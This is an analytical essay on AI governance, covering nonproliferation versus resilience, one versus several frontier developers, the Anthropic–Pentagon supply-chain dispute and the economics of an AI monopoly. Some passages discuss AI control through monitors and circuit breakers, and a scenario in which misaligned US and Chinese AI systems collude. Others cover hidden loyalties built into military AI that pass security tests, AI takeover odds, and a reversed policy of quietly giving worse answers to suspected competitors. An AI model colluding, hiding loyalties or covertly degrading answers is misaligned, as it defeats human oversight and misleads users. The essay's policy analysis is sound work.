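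Restrictions could also leave a country with no other defence if they fail. Suppose a government trusts its licensing system to keep hacking tools away from criminals, and so spends little on protecting hospitals. If a thief publishes a model's weights, the hospitals would have little protection. The same could happen if the developer's safety training failed or an adversary trained a similar model. And if only a few companies can build the best models, only their researchers have the deep access that safety research needs. Outsiders would have trouble checking the companies' assurances.

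Alexander and colleagues at the AI Futures Project find the argument about single points of failure unconvincing. They ask whether a government that wanted to tighten sanctions on terrorists after an attack would rather deal with a few large banks or thousands of cryptocurrencies. Their example concerns how quickly a government can respond, while the Windows example concerns how far the damage spreads, and both matter. If a developer runs its model on its own computers and attackers get around the safeguards, every application that uses the model is vulnerable. But the developer can also repair the model for everyone at once, whereas nobody can make the owners of thousands of downloaded copies install a repair. Concentration can therefore make failures larger and corrections faster, and which effect matters more depends on whether the developer notices the problem in time.

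The claim that nonproliferation is infeasible is also in tension with the claim that it is harmful. If everyone ignored a ban on open weights, capable models would be as common as before and the market would be no more concentrated. The ban would do the harm that Narayanan and Kapoor describe only if honest developers obeyed it while criminals and hostile states did not. This is quite plausible, because an American ban would stop an American company from publishing its weights, but a criminal could still download a Chinese model.

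The two claims fit other policies less well. Export controls on chips mainly restrict foreign buyers, so they need not reduce competition between American developers. The claim that restrictions will crowd out other defences depends on how governments divide their attention, so it may be true of some governments but not others.

### What resilience would involve

Resilience means preparing before harm occurs to limit the damage. Narayanan and Kapoor take their account of it from the legal scholars Marchant and Stevens, who compare it with three other ways of governing a new technology: risk analysis and precaution, which apply before any harm occurs, and liability, which applies afterwards. Narayanan and Kapoor think AI's risks are too hard to foresee for the first two to work well. Liability does better, but courts may struggle to establish what caused an injury, and the fear of lawsuits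 may discourage useful work.

Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish shocks from harm. The theft of a model that is good at hacking is a shock, but it doesn't necessarily harm anyone. A hospital that has already fixed its software may avoid harm, and one that hasn't may still recover quickly if it keeps copies of its records offline. Resilience includes both avoiding harm and recovering from it.

Narayanan and Kapoor sort resilience measures into four categories:

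| Category | Examples | If AI became a superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| Protecting society's foundations | A free press, fair labour markets | Still useful |
| Building the capacity to respond | Research on risks, disclosure by developers, technical experts in government, public understanding of AI | Still useful |
| Defences for any future | Early-warning systems, help for defenders to adopt AI, incident reports, legal protection for researchers and whistleblowers | Still useful |
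| Promoting competition and wide access | Open model releases, AI for defenders, several regulators instead of one | Could make AI harder to control |

Narayanan and Kapoor recommend that policymakers pursue the competition and access measures "cautiously" for now, and prepare to change course if AI develops differently. They have fewer reservations about the other measures in the table. A government could adopt all of those while banning open weights or even merging its AI developers. The case for resilience is therefore broader and less controversial than the case for distributing AI.

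Narayanan and Kapoor use self-driving cars as an example of supervision by several regulators. Federal, state and local authorities in the United States supervised the industry separately, and companies knew they could lose their licences. Cruise did lose its licence, and Narayanan and Kapoor think this was a large part of why it fell behind Waymo, its more careful rival. But a model that anyone can download would be harder for several regulators to supervise than a car, because a city can confine a car to certain streets or withdraw its permit.

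### Who should be in control

The disagreement about nonproliferation is also about who should decide how people use AI. Narayanan and Kapoor rank the possible decision-makers from most to least centralised: governments, model developers, application developers, deployers and end users. A deployer is an organisation that puts a finished system into use, such as a hospital using a chatbot. People with a nonproliferation mindset want control to be as centralised as possible, while those with a resilience mindset usually want it to be as decentralised as possible.

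Suppose the hospital's doctors ask the chatbot about dangerous doses of drugs. A model developer worried about poisoners could train the model to refuse all such questions, including the doctors'. The hospital could instead allow the questions, record them and have a pharmacist check any unusual prescription. The hospital knows who is asking and why, but it has no control over a poisoner who uses the same model at home. Local control therefore works best when the people in charge want to prevent the harm.

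Narayanan and Kapoor see a paradox in some top-down attempts to make models safer, because these can give models more data and independence, the sort of power that people who fear superintelligence want to keep from them. A developer that trusts a model to judge its users' intentions may give it access to their search histories so that it can judge better, and may let it make more decisions without human approval. The paradox doesn't apply to every measure Narayanan and Kapoor criticise. They also object to making models "forget" knowledge that has both good and bad uses, but removing a model's knowledge of pathogens gives it no extra power.

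Much of this programme requires only wide access to capable models. A water company needs an AI that can find flaws in its software, but it doesn't need many developers to be able to train one. Outside safety researchers need close access to a frontier model, which a single developer could provide. Davidson and Hadshar's single pre-training body, which would have to share its models with many companies, could meet both needs.

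But every application would then be based on one model, and everyone would rely on one organisation to keep sharing. Narayanan and Kapoor's arguments about shared flaws and market concentration therefore require several developers, though two or three might be enough if their models differed enough and customers could easily switch. The only method of promoting competition they name in their list is open releases, which don't spread the ability to pre-train.

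### Whether people can stay in control

The safety argument depends on people being able to control advanced AI. In their 2025 guide, Narayanan and Kapoor write that controlling AI without aligning it is possible and "doesn't even seem particularly hard". They have in mind methods that engineers already use. A company can give an AI system access only to the files it needs, monitor it for unusual behaviour, and install a circuit breaker that shuts it down when it crosses a limit. Simpler, more reliable AI systems can supervise more capable ones. Narayanan and Kapoor think this will be enough because they don't expect AI to become much more capable than people who use AI.

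Alexander and colleagues at the AI Futures Project agree that control is useful while AI is close to human ability. But they expect AI to start improving itself (recursive self-improvement) within two to ten years and to become far more capable than people. They compare near-human AI to a spammer and the more capable AI to a national intelligence agency. A good password will stop a spammer, but an agency can recruit the target's own employees, so organisations that expect such enemies take great care to employ loyal people. In this analogy, aligning AI corresponds to employing loyal people.

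If Alexander and colleagues are right, giving more defenders AI may not help. In one version of their scenario, the United States and China use AI systems to defend against each other, but both systems are misaligned and make a deal with each other instead. A scenario can't show that this is likely, but it identifies a case in which resilience fails because the AI systems that are supposed to protect society are themselves the threat. Alexander and colleagues accept that defence might still work if some systems were aligned and others were not. The number of developers could then matter a great deal, provided they didn't all make the same mistake.

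Narayanan and Kapoor also assume that organisations will test AI thoroughly before trusting it with important decisions. For example, they expect that if a robot stole paperclips because its owner told it to fetch some as fast as possible, the owner would shut it down long before anyone gave it more responsibility. Alexander and colleagues reply with the case of Grok, the chatbot on Elon Musk's social network X, which called itself "MechaHitler" after an update that they describe as untested. The company briefly withdrew the chatbot, then restored it, and millions of people kept asking it factual questions. This is good evidence that a large company may deploy AI carelessly and keep its customers, but much weaker evidence about whether people could control a more capable system if they tried.

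In the guide, Narayanan and Kapoor complain that Alexander mostly talks past them. They think many limits on an AI system's power lie outside the system, so it could not remove them by improving its own design. A drug invented by an AI, for example, would still have to go through clinical trials. But they also say that if they are wrong, they are more likely to be wrong "wholesale" than slightly, which is a good reason to take the fallback plan seriously.

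The two camps have tried to find policies that both could support. Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues (2025) wrote a joint statement, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, with Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and a third author of *AI 2027*. The magazine Asterisk published it that November. According to a published abstract, they agree that alignment remains unsolved and that safety therefore can't rely on training alone. They want to stop AI from controlling critical systems by itself, require openness and independent audits from developers, and prevent unmonitored recursive self-improvement.

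The last of these is a precaution against something that may never happen, and it applies to developers' work before they release a model. It would also be easier to enforce with three frontier developers than with thirty, so even a policy that both camps support becomes harder to carry out as AI development spreads.

In 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that the theory would hold even if AI began to improve itself, but Narayanan has since put a clearer condition on it. In *What will be left for us to work on?* (Narayanan, 2026), a talk at a machine-learning conference, he said the theory was correct "unless and until" there was a discontinuity, such as one caused by recursive self-improvement. He takes that possibility seriously but is not very worried about it, and he argues that no laboratory breakthrough will suddenly put everyone out of work.

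A government that changed course could merge several regulators into one, but it could not recall published weights, and users could keep improving the older models. It would therefore have to decide before each release whether the next model was too dangerous to publish. Narayanan and Kapoor plan to turn their Holistic Agent Leaderboard into a warning system that detects when AI agents become capable enough to transform particular fields. Such a system would be most useful if governments agreed beforehand which results should halt open releases.

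### Thompson and the case for extraordinary measures

Some people accept Narayanan and Kapoor's view of the economy but not their view of safety. In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, the journalist Derek Thompson (2026) agrees that AI has so far affected jobs much as an ordinary technology would. But he is alarmed by the risk of cyberattacks and biological weapons, and stresses that new AI systems can have dangerous abilities their developers did not expect. He thinks these dangers justify extraordinary government action, including stopping companies from selling products that are too dangerous.

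Narayanan and Kapoor answered him in May 2026, again through the Knight First Amendment Institute. They accept that slow adoption gives little protection against misuse, because an attacker doesn't have to reorganise a company before using AI. The danger depends on whether a new capability helps attackers more than defenders. They also agree that some precautions may be justified, but they want stronger reasons for measures that they consider extraordinary. They identify three marks of such measures:

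- They restrict an activity because of harm that someone expects, without evidence that it has occurred.
- They limit the freedom of people who are not directly responsible for the harm.
- They bypass the normal process of government, for example through an emergency declaration.

A measure may have some of these features and not others. If Congress required a licence for every frontier model, the law would be precautionary and would restrict companies because of what their customers might do, but it would not bypass the normal process. Whether a measure restricts the party responsible also depends on the danger. If a company's own AI system breaks into a hospital without instructions, rather than a hacker doing so with a model the company sold, restricting the company means restricting the party that caused the harm.

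These distinctions make Narayanan and Kapoor more tolerant of some restrictions than they were in 2025, when they listed export controls among the nonproliferation policies that governments should reject. They now call chip controls a modest intervention about which reasonable people can disagree, although they still doubt that the controls can stop dangerous capabilities from spreading.

Narayanan and Kapoor compare stricter controls on AI with the effort to stop the spread of nuclear weapons, which has taken inspections, decades of diplomacy and even military confrontation. That effort has partly worked because a bomb requires enriched uranium or a similar material that is hard to obtain. They argue that AI has no such physical bottleneck. Their argument applies better to running a small downloaded model, which takes fairly modest equipment, than to training a frontier model, which still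 depends on a few chip suppliers.

They also compare AI to encryption. The American government once restricted exports of encryption software, proposed that every product include a backdoor for investigators, and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released such software. Courts and later administrations reversed the restrictions, and encryption became essential to online banking and shopping. As a counterexample, Narayanan and Kapoor mention that Americans accepted a lasting expansion of surveillance after terrorists began using dynamite. These cases are precedents for both restraint and control, but neither shows how dangerous the next AI model will be.

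Narayanan and Kapoor fear that controls on AI would keep expanding. A government that wanted to keep a capability from spreading might begin by licensing companies, then restrict open weights and perhaps even the movement of researchers between countries. They ask supporters of extraordinary measures to say where those measures would stop. As a warning, they cite the American government's designation of Anthropic as a supply-chain risk. The designation is a reason to worry about how officials use power over AI companies, but it doesn't show that licensing would inevitably lead to controls on researchers.

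### What a few months are worth

Narayanan and Kapoor estimate that the best models are at most a few months ahead of what the public can use. If restrictions can delay access by only that long, they argue, governments should concentrate on preparing for everyone to have the same capabilities. Their estimate of what the public can use includes both open-weight models and models that developers sell over the internet and can withhold from customers they find suspicious.

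A few months could also be valuable. Suppose a power company needs six months to repair the flaws that a new model can find. If attackers get the model at the same time as the company, they have six months to strike. If the company gets it four months earlier, the attackers have only two. The same head start would help a hospital that needs five years to replace its computers much less, reducing its exposure from 60 months to 56. Restrictions and resilience can therefore work together, because defenders who can act quickly gain the most from a delay.

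Narayanan and Kapoor partly accept this. They say that voluntary testing before release could help defenders prepare, if companies and the government do it well, and that restricting access to advanced AI might help in the short run. They object to relying on restrictions as the main defence, because a breakthrough that made training much cheaper could then give attackers new abilities while hospitals and power companies were still unprepared.

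Cybersecurity is their best evidence that society can adapt. For years, automatic tools have found far more software flaws than people could, and anyone can download many of these tools for free. Defenders benefited more than attackers because they knew their own systems better and could fix the flaws they found. But in the early years of the internet, teenagers brought down major websites and malicious programs caused billions of dollars in damage. Narayanan and Kapoor think earlier government help might have reduced this damage, and they warn that schools, hospitals and small public agencies are badly prepared for attackers with AI.

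For biological weapons, Narayanan and Kapoor would concentrate defenses on the steps that come after an attacker has the information. The attacker still has to obtain materials and equipment and learn laboratory skills that are hard to pick up from written instructions. Governments can track dangerous materials, have companies screen orders for synthetic DNA, and ask trusted experts to test the controls by trying to get around them. These measures also work against attackers who don't use AI. They would be less effective against a state with its own laboratories, or if AI made the necessary skills easier to learn.

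### Who would build the defences?

Narayanan and Kapoor concede that governments have been bad at building resilience. It requires legislators to find money, agencies to cooperate, and thousands of organisations to improve their own defences. This is difficult in the United States because so many people in government can block or delay a decision. In May 2026, Narayanan and Kapoor could point to no concrete federal action even on measures that both sides of the debate support, such as audits and legal protection for safety researchers. Restrictions are more tempting because the president can impose some of them alone and the burden falls on the companies that create the risk.

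Narayanan and Kapoor answer that the government should get better at ordinary policymaking, which would also help with future technologies. That is a sensible goal, but it leaves open what policymakers should do in the meantime. Narayanan and Kapoor worry about a country that restricts AI and neglects its defences, but their description of American government makes it just as likely that powerful models will spread widely while hospitals remain unprotected. They would reply that the models will spread within months anyway. Even so, the government could try to give hospitals and power companies early access to each new model and ask the developer to delay publishing its weights until those organisations have used it.

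Companies and security researchers can do some of the work without government. They built many of the tools that protect the internet, and software companies pay outsiders who report flaws. Public money matters more for rural schools and small water companies, which fewer people have a commercial reason to protect.

Weak government is also a problem for the alternative. Officials who can't persuade hospitals to update their software may not be able to run a competent licensing system. They would need inspectors who understood frontier models and could resist pressure from the companies that built them. Without such inspectors, the government would have to take the developers' word that their models were safe.

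## Several developers as a check on political power

Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to change society over decades. Other opponents of centralisation think it could surpass people within years, which is why they don't want one organisation to control it. They worry less that officials will be too weak to regulate AI than that AI will make officials or executives too powerful to remove.

In a note for Forethought, Davidson and Hadshar compare a single Western AGI project with several projects by how hard developers would race, how easily a thief could steal a model, and how far power would concentrate. They can't tell whether centralising would ease the race with China or make theft less likely. They are more confident that it would concentrate power, so they tentatively conclude that centralising would do more harm than good.

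### Racing with China and guarding the weights

Merging the Western developers would end the race between them. Davidson and Hadshar think this gain may be smaller than it looks, because teams inside one project can race each other, and a government can restrain several companies by regulation without a merger. Rivalry also has some benefits, since it leads companies to look for faults in each other's systems, publish safety research to appear responsible, and build safer products if customers want them and can recognise them.

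The effect on China is harder to predict. A country with a long lead can slow down and stay ahead, so speeding up American development might reduce racing later. Suppose American companies would build AGI in 24 months and China in 30. If the Americans pooled their chips and finished in 20, their lead would grow from six months to ten, and they could use some of the extra time for safety work. But China might merge its own developers in response and finish in 26 months, which would cut the lead back to six. If bureaucracy then delayed the American project by three months, the lead would fall to three. These numbers are invented, but Davidson and Hadshar take all of these effects seriously. They add that fewer projects might produce fewer new ideas, and that China might try to slow the Americans by blockading Taiwan.

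A lead also helps a country only if it is willing to give some of it up. If politicians had justified the merger as a way to beat China, they would find it harder to approve a pause at the crucial moment, even with a comfortable lead.

The security argument is just as uncertain. A single project could have the government's best protection and fewer separate systems to defend. But some weaknesses grow with the total number of people and buildings. If three companies employ 2,000 people each and the project that replaces them employs 8,000, a foreign agency has 2,000 more people to bribe. Such a tempting target might also attract attacks before its defences were ready. Davidson and Hadshar see no reason in principle why the government couldn't secure several companies instead.

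Centralising AI development might well keep dangerous models from criminals and small states, because better defences would probably stop most of them. It is less likely to prevent theft by China, which would affect the race most, because China has far more skill and money and would have a stronger motive to attack a single project.

### How one project gathers power

Davidson and Hadshar describe three ways a single project would concentrate power. One is that no competitor could expose its malpractice. Suppose the project assured Congress that its model gave impartial advice about elections. Few outsiders would know how a developer might train in a subtle bias, and fewer would have the computing power to look for one. A competing developer would have both the knowledge and the computing power, and could win customers by publishing what it found.

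A lone project would also have no commercial reason to sell its best systems. It could sell an older model and use the new one to plan its own political strategy, leaving newspapers, courts and opposition parties with inferior tools. This disadvantage would matter more as AI improves, and Davidson and Hadshar have in mind systems far more useful than today's chatbots. But even in a competitive market, a developer may keep a model private if it earns more by speeding up the developer's own research than it would from customers.

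The last danger is that the project would merge with the executive, meaning the president and the departments under the president's control. Davidson and Hadshar expect the US government to work closely with AI developers however many there are. But there is only one president, with limited time, so officials couldn't work as closely with each of five companies as they could with a single project. If the two merged, the project would gain access to the state's other resources, and neither the project nor the executive would remain independent enough to restrain the other.

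A well-designed project could reduce these dangers. The law might require it to publish its risk assessments and to let many companies sell versions of its models, and might forbid it to lobby politicians, buy advertising or invest in the media. Davidson and Hadshar still think such rules would check its power less than rivals would, because a policy is easier to reverse than competitive pressure. If a single project stopped sharing its models, Congress would have to notice, agree on a response and enforce it against an organisation that the army and much of the government might depend on.

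James Madison, one of the framers of the US Constitution, had the same doubt about written limits on power, which he called "parchment barriers". Ball (2026), in *Introducing Intelligence Age*, quotes him at the start of a new OpenAI blog about how free societies should adapt to AI. Madison's solution was to give each branch of government the means and motive to resist the others, and rival developers play a similar part in Davidson and Hadshar's argument. But rivalry also depends on policy, since a government can approve or even order a merger. The advantage of rivals over written rules is that officials can ignore a rule quietly but need a public act to remove a rival.

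### Why the verdict is tentative

Davidson and Hadshar's conclusion depends on how they weigh a dictatorship against a catastrophe caused by AI itself. They put the chance of doom from misaligned AI below 10 per cent, which they acknowledge is lower than many people's estimates. Suppose that centralising raises the chance of a permanent dictatorship from 3 to 8 per cent and cuts the chance of an AI takeover by a fifth. If the two outcomes are equally bad, centralising does more harm than good when it lowers the chance of takeover from 10 to 8 per cent, but looks worthwhile when it lowers it from 50 to 40, because that drop is larger than the 5-point rise in the chance of dictatorship. Davidson and Hadshar doubt that centralising would reduce the chance of takeover by much.

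Davidson and Hadshar list other ways they might be wrong. Perhaps only a single project could protect its weights, or regulators would fail to restrain a race between companies. China might lack the chips to respond to an American merger. Someone might also invent a reliable way to make a single project share its systems and to prevent a coup, though Davidson and Hadshar have seen no convincing plan for this.

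Some people favour designing a good single project now because they think AI development will end up in one place anyway. Davidson and Hadshar agree that this would make sense if centralisation were inevitable, but they don't think it is. Rising costs may leave fewer developers but still more than one, and governments could limit the leading developer's advantage, for instance by making it sell older models' weights to its rivals.

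Davidson and Hadshar think that getting a good version of either arrangement matters more than choosing between a single project and several companies. An accountable single project could be better than several badly regulated companies, and several well-regulated companies could be better than an unaccountable monopoly. Both good versions need a competent government, so a country that could run one would have a fair chance of running the other. For that reason, they most want work on measures that help in either case, such as methods for detecting hidden loyalties in AI systems.

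### Coups without soldiers

Seizing a country has always required the cooperation of many people. In August 1991, when hardline Soviet officials tried to take power in Moscow, members of an elite KGB unit refused to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup collapsed within days. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* that advanced AI could remove the need for such cooperation, even in established democracies.

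"AI-Enabled Coups" describes three routes to a coup. A head of state could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems loyal only to that leader. The leaders of an AI project could build a hidden loyalty to themselves into the systems they supply. Military robots, for example, could pass every security test and later help overthrow the government. Or a few senior people could keep for themselves AI systems with superhuman skill in hacking, weapons design, persuasion and strategy, and use them to build up power until they could take over.

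Several developers would obstruct some of these steps far more than others:

| Step | What several developers would change |
|---|---|
| Replacing people with obedient AI | Very little. The ruler needs only one willing supplier, and may be acting within the law until late in the process. |
| Hiding a loyalty in an AI system | Something. Rivals know how to look for one, but they need access to the system, and its owner or the army may refuse. |
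| Keeping the most powerful AI for a small group | A great deal, if rivals are close behind and sell what they build. Nothing, if one developer is far ahead. |

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar recommend that governments buy AI for critical systems from several independent suppliers. How a government connects those systems matters as much as how many it buys. Suppose each of three suppliers has a 5 per cent chance of having hidden a loyalty in its system, independently of the others. If any one system can launch armed drones alone, the chance that a disloyal system can do so is 14 per cent, compared with 5 per cent for a single supplier. If two of the three must approve every launch, the chance that disloyal systems can launch them is 0.7 per cent, even assuming that two disloyal systems would cooperate.

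Neither arrangement would stop a president whom all three systems were built to obey. For that case, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposes requiring autonomous weapons to respond to court orders and legislation as well as to commanders, perhaps by giving judges or a legal panel an off switch. It would also ban the use of fully autonomous weapons inside the country. Davidson and Hadshar distrust written rules of this kind, but a working off switch is harder to ignore than a rule on paper, and competing developers could not replace it, however many there were.

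### Warnings from inside the industry

AI executives have made similar arguments about concentrated power, usually in ways that suit their companies. In August 2026, Sam Altman told the podcaster David Senra that he feared a handful of companies or people would end up controlling AI (SiliconANGLE, *Sam Altman voices fears that control of AI could be centered*, 2026). On another podcast, quoted by News Anyway, he described the choice as "AI authoritarianism or liberty" and said that trading liberty for safety had always been a net loss in the long run, though laws against drink-driving seem to be a counterexample.

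OpenAI is one of the few companies that could gain the control Altman warns about. It keeps the weights of its flagship models secret, so customers need its permission to use them. It also sells access, so it would lose revenue if a government restricted who could use powerful models. Altman's argument may still be sound, but it applies to OpenAI as much as to its competitors.

In *The Adolescence of Technology*, an essay published in January 2026, Amodei lists four groups that might seize power, starting with the most serious threat: the Chinese Communist Party, democracies with advanced AI, undemocratic countries that host large data centres, and AI companies. He admits that it is awkward for the head of an AI company to include the last. Companies lack a state's legitimacy and armed forces, but they have the most expertise, and some could try to manipulate many millions of users through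 their products. He suggests that they publicly promise not to stockpile military hardware, use their products for propaganda or let individuals use huge amounts of computing power without accountability.

Like the Forethought researchers, Amodei fears that AI will let rulers do without human cooperation. Even autocrats need people to carry out their orders, and people sometimes refuse. His main worry about autonomous weapons is that commanding a drone army would require too few "fingers on the button."

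But Amodei wants a coalition of democracies to have the strongest AI and to deny China advanced chips and the machines that make them. He argues that only comparably powerful AI can defend a country against AI-controlled drones or hacking, so a balance of power requires more than one country to have it. Within democracies, he thinks AI will soon be too capable to entrust fully to either governments or companies. His position would benefit Anthropic, which sells AI to the American military and intelligence agencies and competes with Chinese developers. But it is not purely self-serving, since he also calls for binding tests that could block the release of Anthropic's own models.

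Andy Konwinski, a co-founder of the software company Databricks and the AI search company Perplexity, criticizes the leading companies more sharply. In *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, he objects to an Anthropic policy under which Claude could give worse answers to people who seemed to be using it to train competing models, without telling them. Anthropic reversed the policy after researchers complained. Konwinski's deeper objection is that the company thought it had the right to make this decision.

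The case shows how a developer can hold back new competitors by using a model that others depend on. It also suggests that criticism can change a company's behaviour, at least when outsiders know what it is doing. A hidden change is harder to punish, because a customer who gets a poor answer may conclude that the model is bad at the task.

Konwinski has interests of his own, since both of his companies have built products on other developers' models. He proposes a research commons, a shared institution with enough computing power for independent scientists to work near the frontier. He accepts that it could not match the largest companies' budgets. It could still provide expert critics who don't work for a developer, though it would need money from governments and donors and help from some of the companies it was meant to scrutinise.

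### Anthropic and the Pentagon

In 2026 a dispute between Anthropic and the US Defense Department tested whether having several suppliers limits political power. Anthropic had signed a $200 million contract with the department in July 2025, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). The department had also made similar agreements with OpenAI that June and with Google and xAI in July. Anthropic later sought assurances that the military would not use Claude for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The department insisted on being free to use Claude for all lawful purposes, and the negotiations failed.

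In March 2026 the government declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two separate laws, as Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) explains. Governments normally use this label against hostile or compromised suppliers. The designation allowed the department to remove Claude from its systems and to stop contractors from using it on department work.

Anthropic challenged each designation in a different court. In August, Judge Rita Lin in California ruled that one was unlawful and that the government had punished the company for its public criticism. She found that officials wanted to make "a public example" of Anthropic and had no real basis for believing it would sabotage its model, according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026).

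On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department reasonably feared Anthropic might alter Claude to stop it from doing work the department considered necessary and within the contract. The majority accepted that the company might have noble intentions, but held that the law concerns "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that the law did not let the government blacklist a contractor for enforcing its restrictions openly and honestly.

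The evidence of danger was weak in places. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer notes that the government dropped its claim that Anthropic could tamper with the government's version of Claude once it was in use. The majority relied instead on Anthropic's role in training the model and its theoretical ability to send updates. It also cited tasks that Claude had reportedly refused, although Anthropic had since resolved those problems. In November the firm reported that Anthropic had challenged the ruling.

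A supporter of the designation could say that rival suppliers protected the public from a company. Voters elect a government, not Anthropic, to decide how to defend the country. If Anthropic had been the only supplier of frontier models, it could have forced its terms on the military. The policy that Konwinski criticised also shows that a developer might quietly change how its model treats certain users, although the restrictions in the Pentagon dispute were open.

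But those restrictions concerned domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons, two of the tools that Amodei fears governments will use against their own people. The other suppliers made it easier for the department to reject the restrictions, because it could give up Claude without giving up AI. The department could have simply ended its contract with Anthropic, but Judge Lin's finding of retaliation suggests that officials also wanted to punish the company. The appeals court said it had "no quarrel" with her separate conclusions. On this evidence, competition helped the state discipline a company more than it protected the public from one.

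Even so, Anthropic could resist in ways that a department of a single state-run project could not. It had other customers and its own lawyers, and it won one of its two cases. The ruling against it in the other did not bar its products from the rest of the federal government. An engineer in a single state-run project who objected to the same uses could have complained to a superior, resigned or leaked documents, but could not have sold a competing product to other customers.

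The appeals court's decision may make other companies less willing to resist the government. According to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation*, the government may now be able to use the same law against any domestic supplier whose restrictions conflict with its operational needs. A company that depends on government contracts would have to consider that risk before refusing the government anything.

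### When more developers make restraint harder

Adding developers makes an abuse easier to stop if any one of them can stop it, but harder if they must all act. Suppose each developer has an independent 20 per cent chance of discovering and exposing a secret surveillance programme. With one developer, the chance of exposure is 20 per cent, and with five it is 67 per cent. Now suppose each has an independent 80 per cent chance of refusing to build the programme. A lone developer would refuse 80 per cent of the time, but all five would refuse only 33 per cent of the time. This is the unilateralist's curse again, except that the government can seek out a company willing to build the programme.

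The developers' chances of refusing are unlikely to be independent in practice. The leading Western developers are all American, and one government can threaten their contracts or change the law for all of them at once. Five companies that have watched what happened to Anthropic may all accept the same terms. The president's limited attention, which Davidson and Hadshar point to, offers less protection in that case, because the president doesn't need to supervise companies that already expect punishment for refusing.

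A handful of companies might also collude. If three developers all kept their best systems for themselves, or all helped with unlawful surveillance, none would have much reason to expose the others, since an accusation would invite one in return. Three companies could maintain this silence more easily than thirty, because each could watch the others closely. Employees and outside researchers would then be more useful critics than rival developers.

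Thirty developers would find it harder to collude, but also harder to agree on limits. If 29 of them refused to sell software for tracking dissidents, the last could take every customer. According to Quartz, Amodei's thesis is that nobody inside the AI race can be trusted to slow it down. UIC Law Library's *Navigating the Anthropic CEO’s Technological Adolescence* objects that he treats the commercial race as a force of nature instead of a choice made by leaders like himself. This is a fair criticism of a company that could stop but doesn't. But it leaves open how that company could stop the others, which is why Amodei also wants rules that bind the whole industry. For surveillance, however, the government that would write the rules may also be the customer.

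Amodei points out that even if several rival states had powerful AI and none could conquer the rest, each could still repress its own people, who would have no comparable AI to defend themselves with. The same could happen within a country if five companies sold their best systems to the police and weaker ones to everyone else. Amodei proposes that anyone facing legal or regulatory action by the government should have access to AI at least as capable as the AI the government uses against them. If a single state project made all the strongest models, the government would have to supply its opponent's AI as well as its own.

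## The antitrust case against an AI monopoly

A monopolist can do harm without threatening democracy, and competition law deals with the more ordinary harms of high prices and poor service. AI is an awkward case because the cost of building a frontier model may favour a single firm even if nobody breaks the law.

### Why one firm may end up in front

The firm with the most customers can spread the cost of training over all of them and undercut its rivals, an advantage economists call economies of scale. There are also economies of scope. A model that plans holidays can check computer code with little alteration, so one general model may cost less than a separate model for each industry. For these reasons, Vipra and Korinek expect the market for frontier models to tend towards natural monopoly.

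A newcomer also needs resources the leaders already have. When Vipra and Korinek wrote in 2023, few engineers knew how to build a frontier model, and those who did seldom left a leading company for a weaker one without a large raise. The biggest technology companies held most of the emails, photographs and documents that people create online. Microsoft had reportedly spent $1.2 billion on a supercomputer for OpenAI. The leaders were also becoming more secretive. OpenAI did not reveal the size or design of GPT-4, citing both competition and safety.

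Being first is not enough to secure a lasting lead. Google's researchers invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models, but OpenAI was the first to make a commercial success of it. Vipra and Korinek think a leader can keep its advantage only by continuing to spend heavily on products, marketing and distribution.

Behind the frontier, the same obstacles are much lower. Smaller models need less computing power, older chips are cheaper, and many more engineers have the necessary skills. Vipra and Korinek therefore expect a few firms to set the price of the best models while many others compete hard to sell weaker ones. A Google engineer claimed in a leaked memo that even the leaders had no lasting protection from competitors, because a cheap model could learn to imitate an expensive one from its answers. Vipra and Korinek cite research that found such copies convincing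 on ordinary questions but much less capable overall. That research dates from 2023, and both the copies and the originals have changed a great deal since.

Even in a market that tends towards natural monopoly, several firms can survive if demand is large enough for each to sell enough to recover its training costs. In *Concentrating Intelligence*, Korinek and Vipra (2024) write more cautiously that economies of scale and scope "may" lead to greater concentration. They are also concerned about tipping, in which a firm's small lead grows until it has nearly the whole market. In their earlier paper, they wanted authorities to keep the market open to challengers without trying to set the number of firms.

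### What customers lose

In the invented example used earlier, training a model costs $5 billion a year and running it costs $1 per unit. Four rivals that each train a model would charge about $3 per unit and sell 10 billion units a year between them. If a single firm replaced them and charged $6, customers who kept buying the same amount would pay $30 billion more a year. Economists call this a transfer, because the money moves from customers to the firm's shareholders. A transfer may be unfair and may fund a lot of lobbying, but it doesn't by itself make society poorer.

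Society becomes poorer when customers stop buying something that is worth more to them than it costs to supply. Suppose that the higher price reduces sales from 10 billion units to 6 billion:

| Per year | Four rivals charging $3 | One firm charging $6 |
|---|---|---|
| Units sold | 10 billion | 6 billion |
| Revenue | $30 billion | $36 billion |
| Running costs | $10 billion | $6 billion |
| Training costs | $20 billion | $5 billion |
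| Profit | None | $25 billion |

The 4 billion unsold units were worth $3 to $6 each to the people who would have bought them, or about $4.50 on average. Running the model would have cost $1 per unit, so society loses about $14 billion of value. For example, a school willing to pay $4 for a unit goes without, even though supplying it would have cost $1.

But society also saves $15 billion by training one model instead of four, so overall it comes out $1 billion ahead, even though customers are $24 billion worse off. Natural monopolies are therefore awkward for competition authorities, because breaking up the firm would help its customers a great deal but leave society as a whole slightly poorer.

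However, the calculation leaves out the improvements that rival research teams might find sooner. Even at the monopolist's lower sales, a year's delay in halving running costs would cost at least $3 billion, more than the monopoly saves. Vipra and Korinek add that a monopolist has less reason to improve quality or protect privacy, since dissatisfied customers can't easily leave. They also say that if AI harms people who neither make nor buy it, selling less of it may be a good thing, just as a monopoly in a polluting industry may leave the air cleaner.

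A monopolist can avoid some of the lost sales by varying how it charges. It might offer the school a discount, or charge each business a fixed fee for access and a smaller fee for each use. More customers would then get the product, but the firm could keep more of its value to them.

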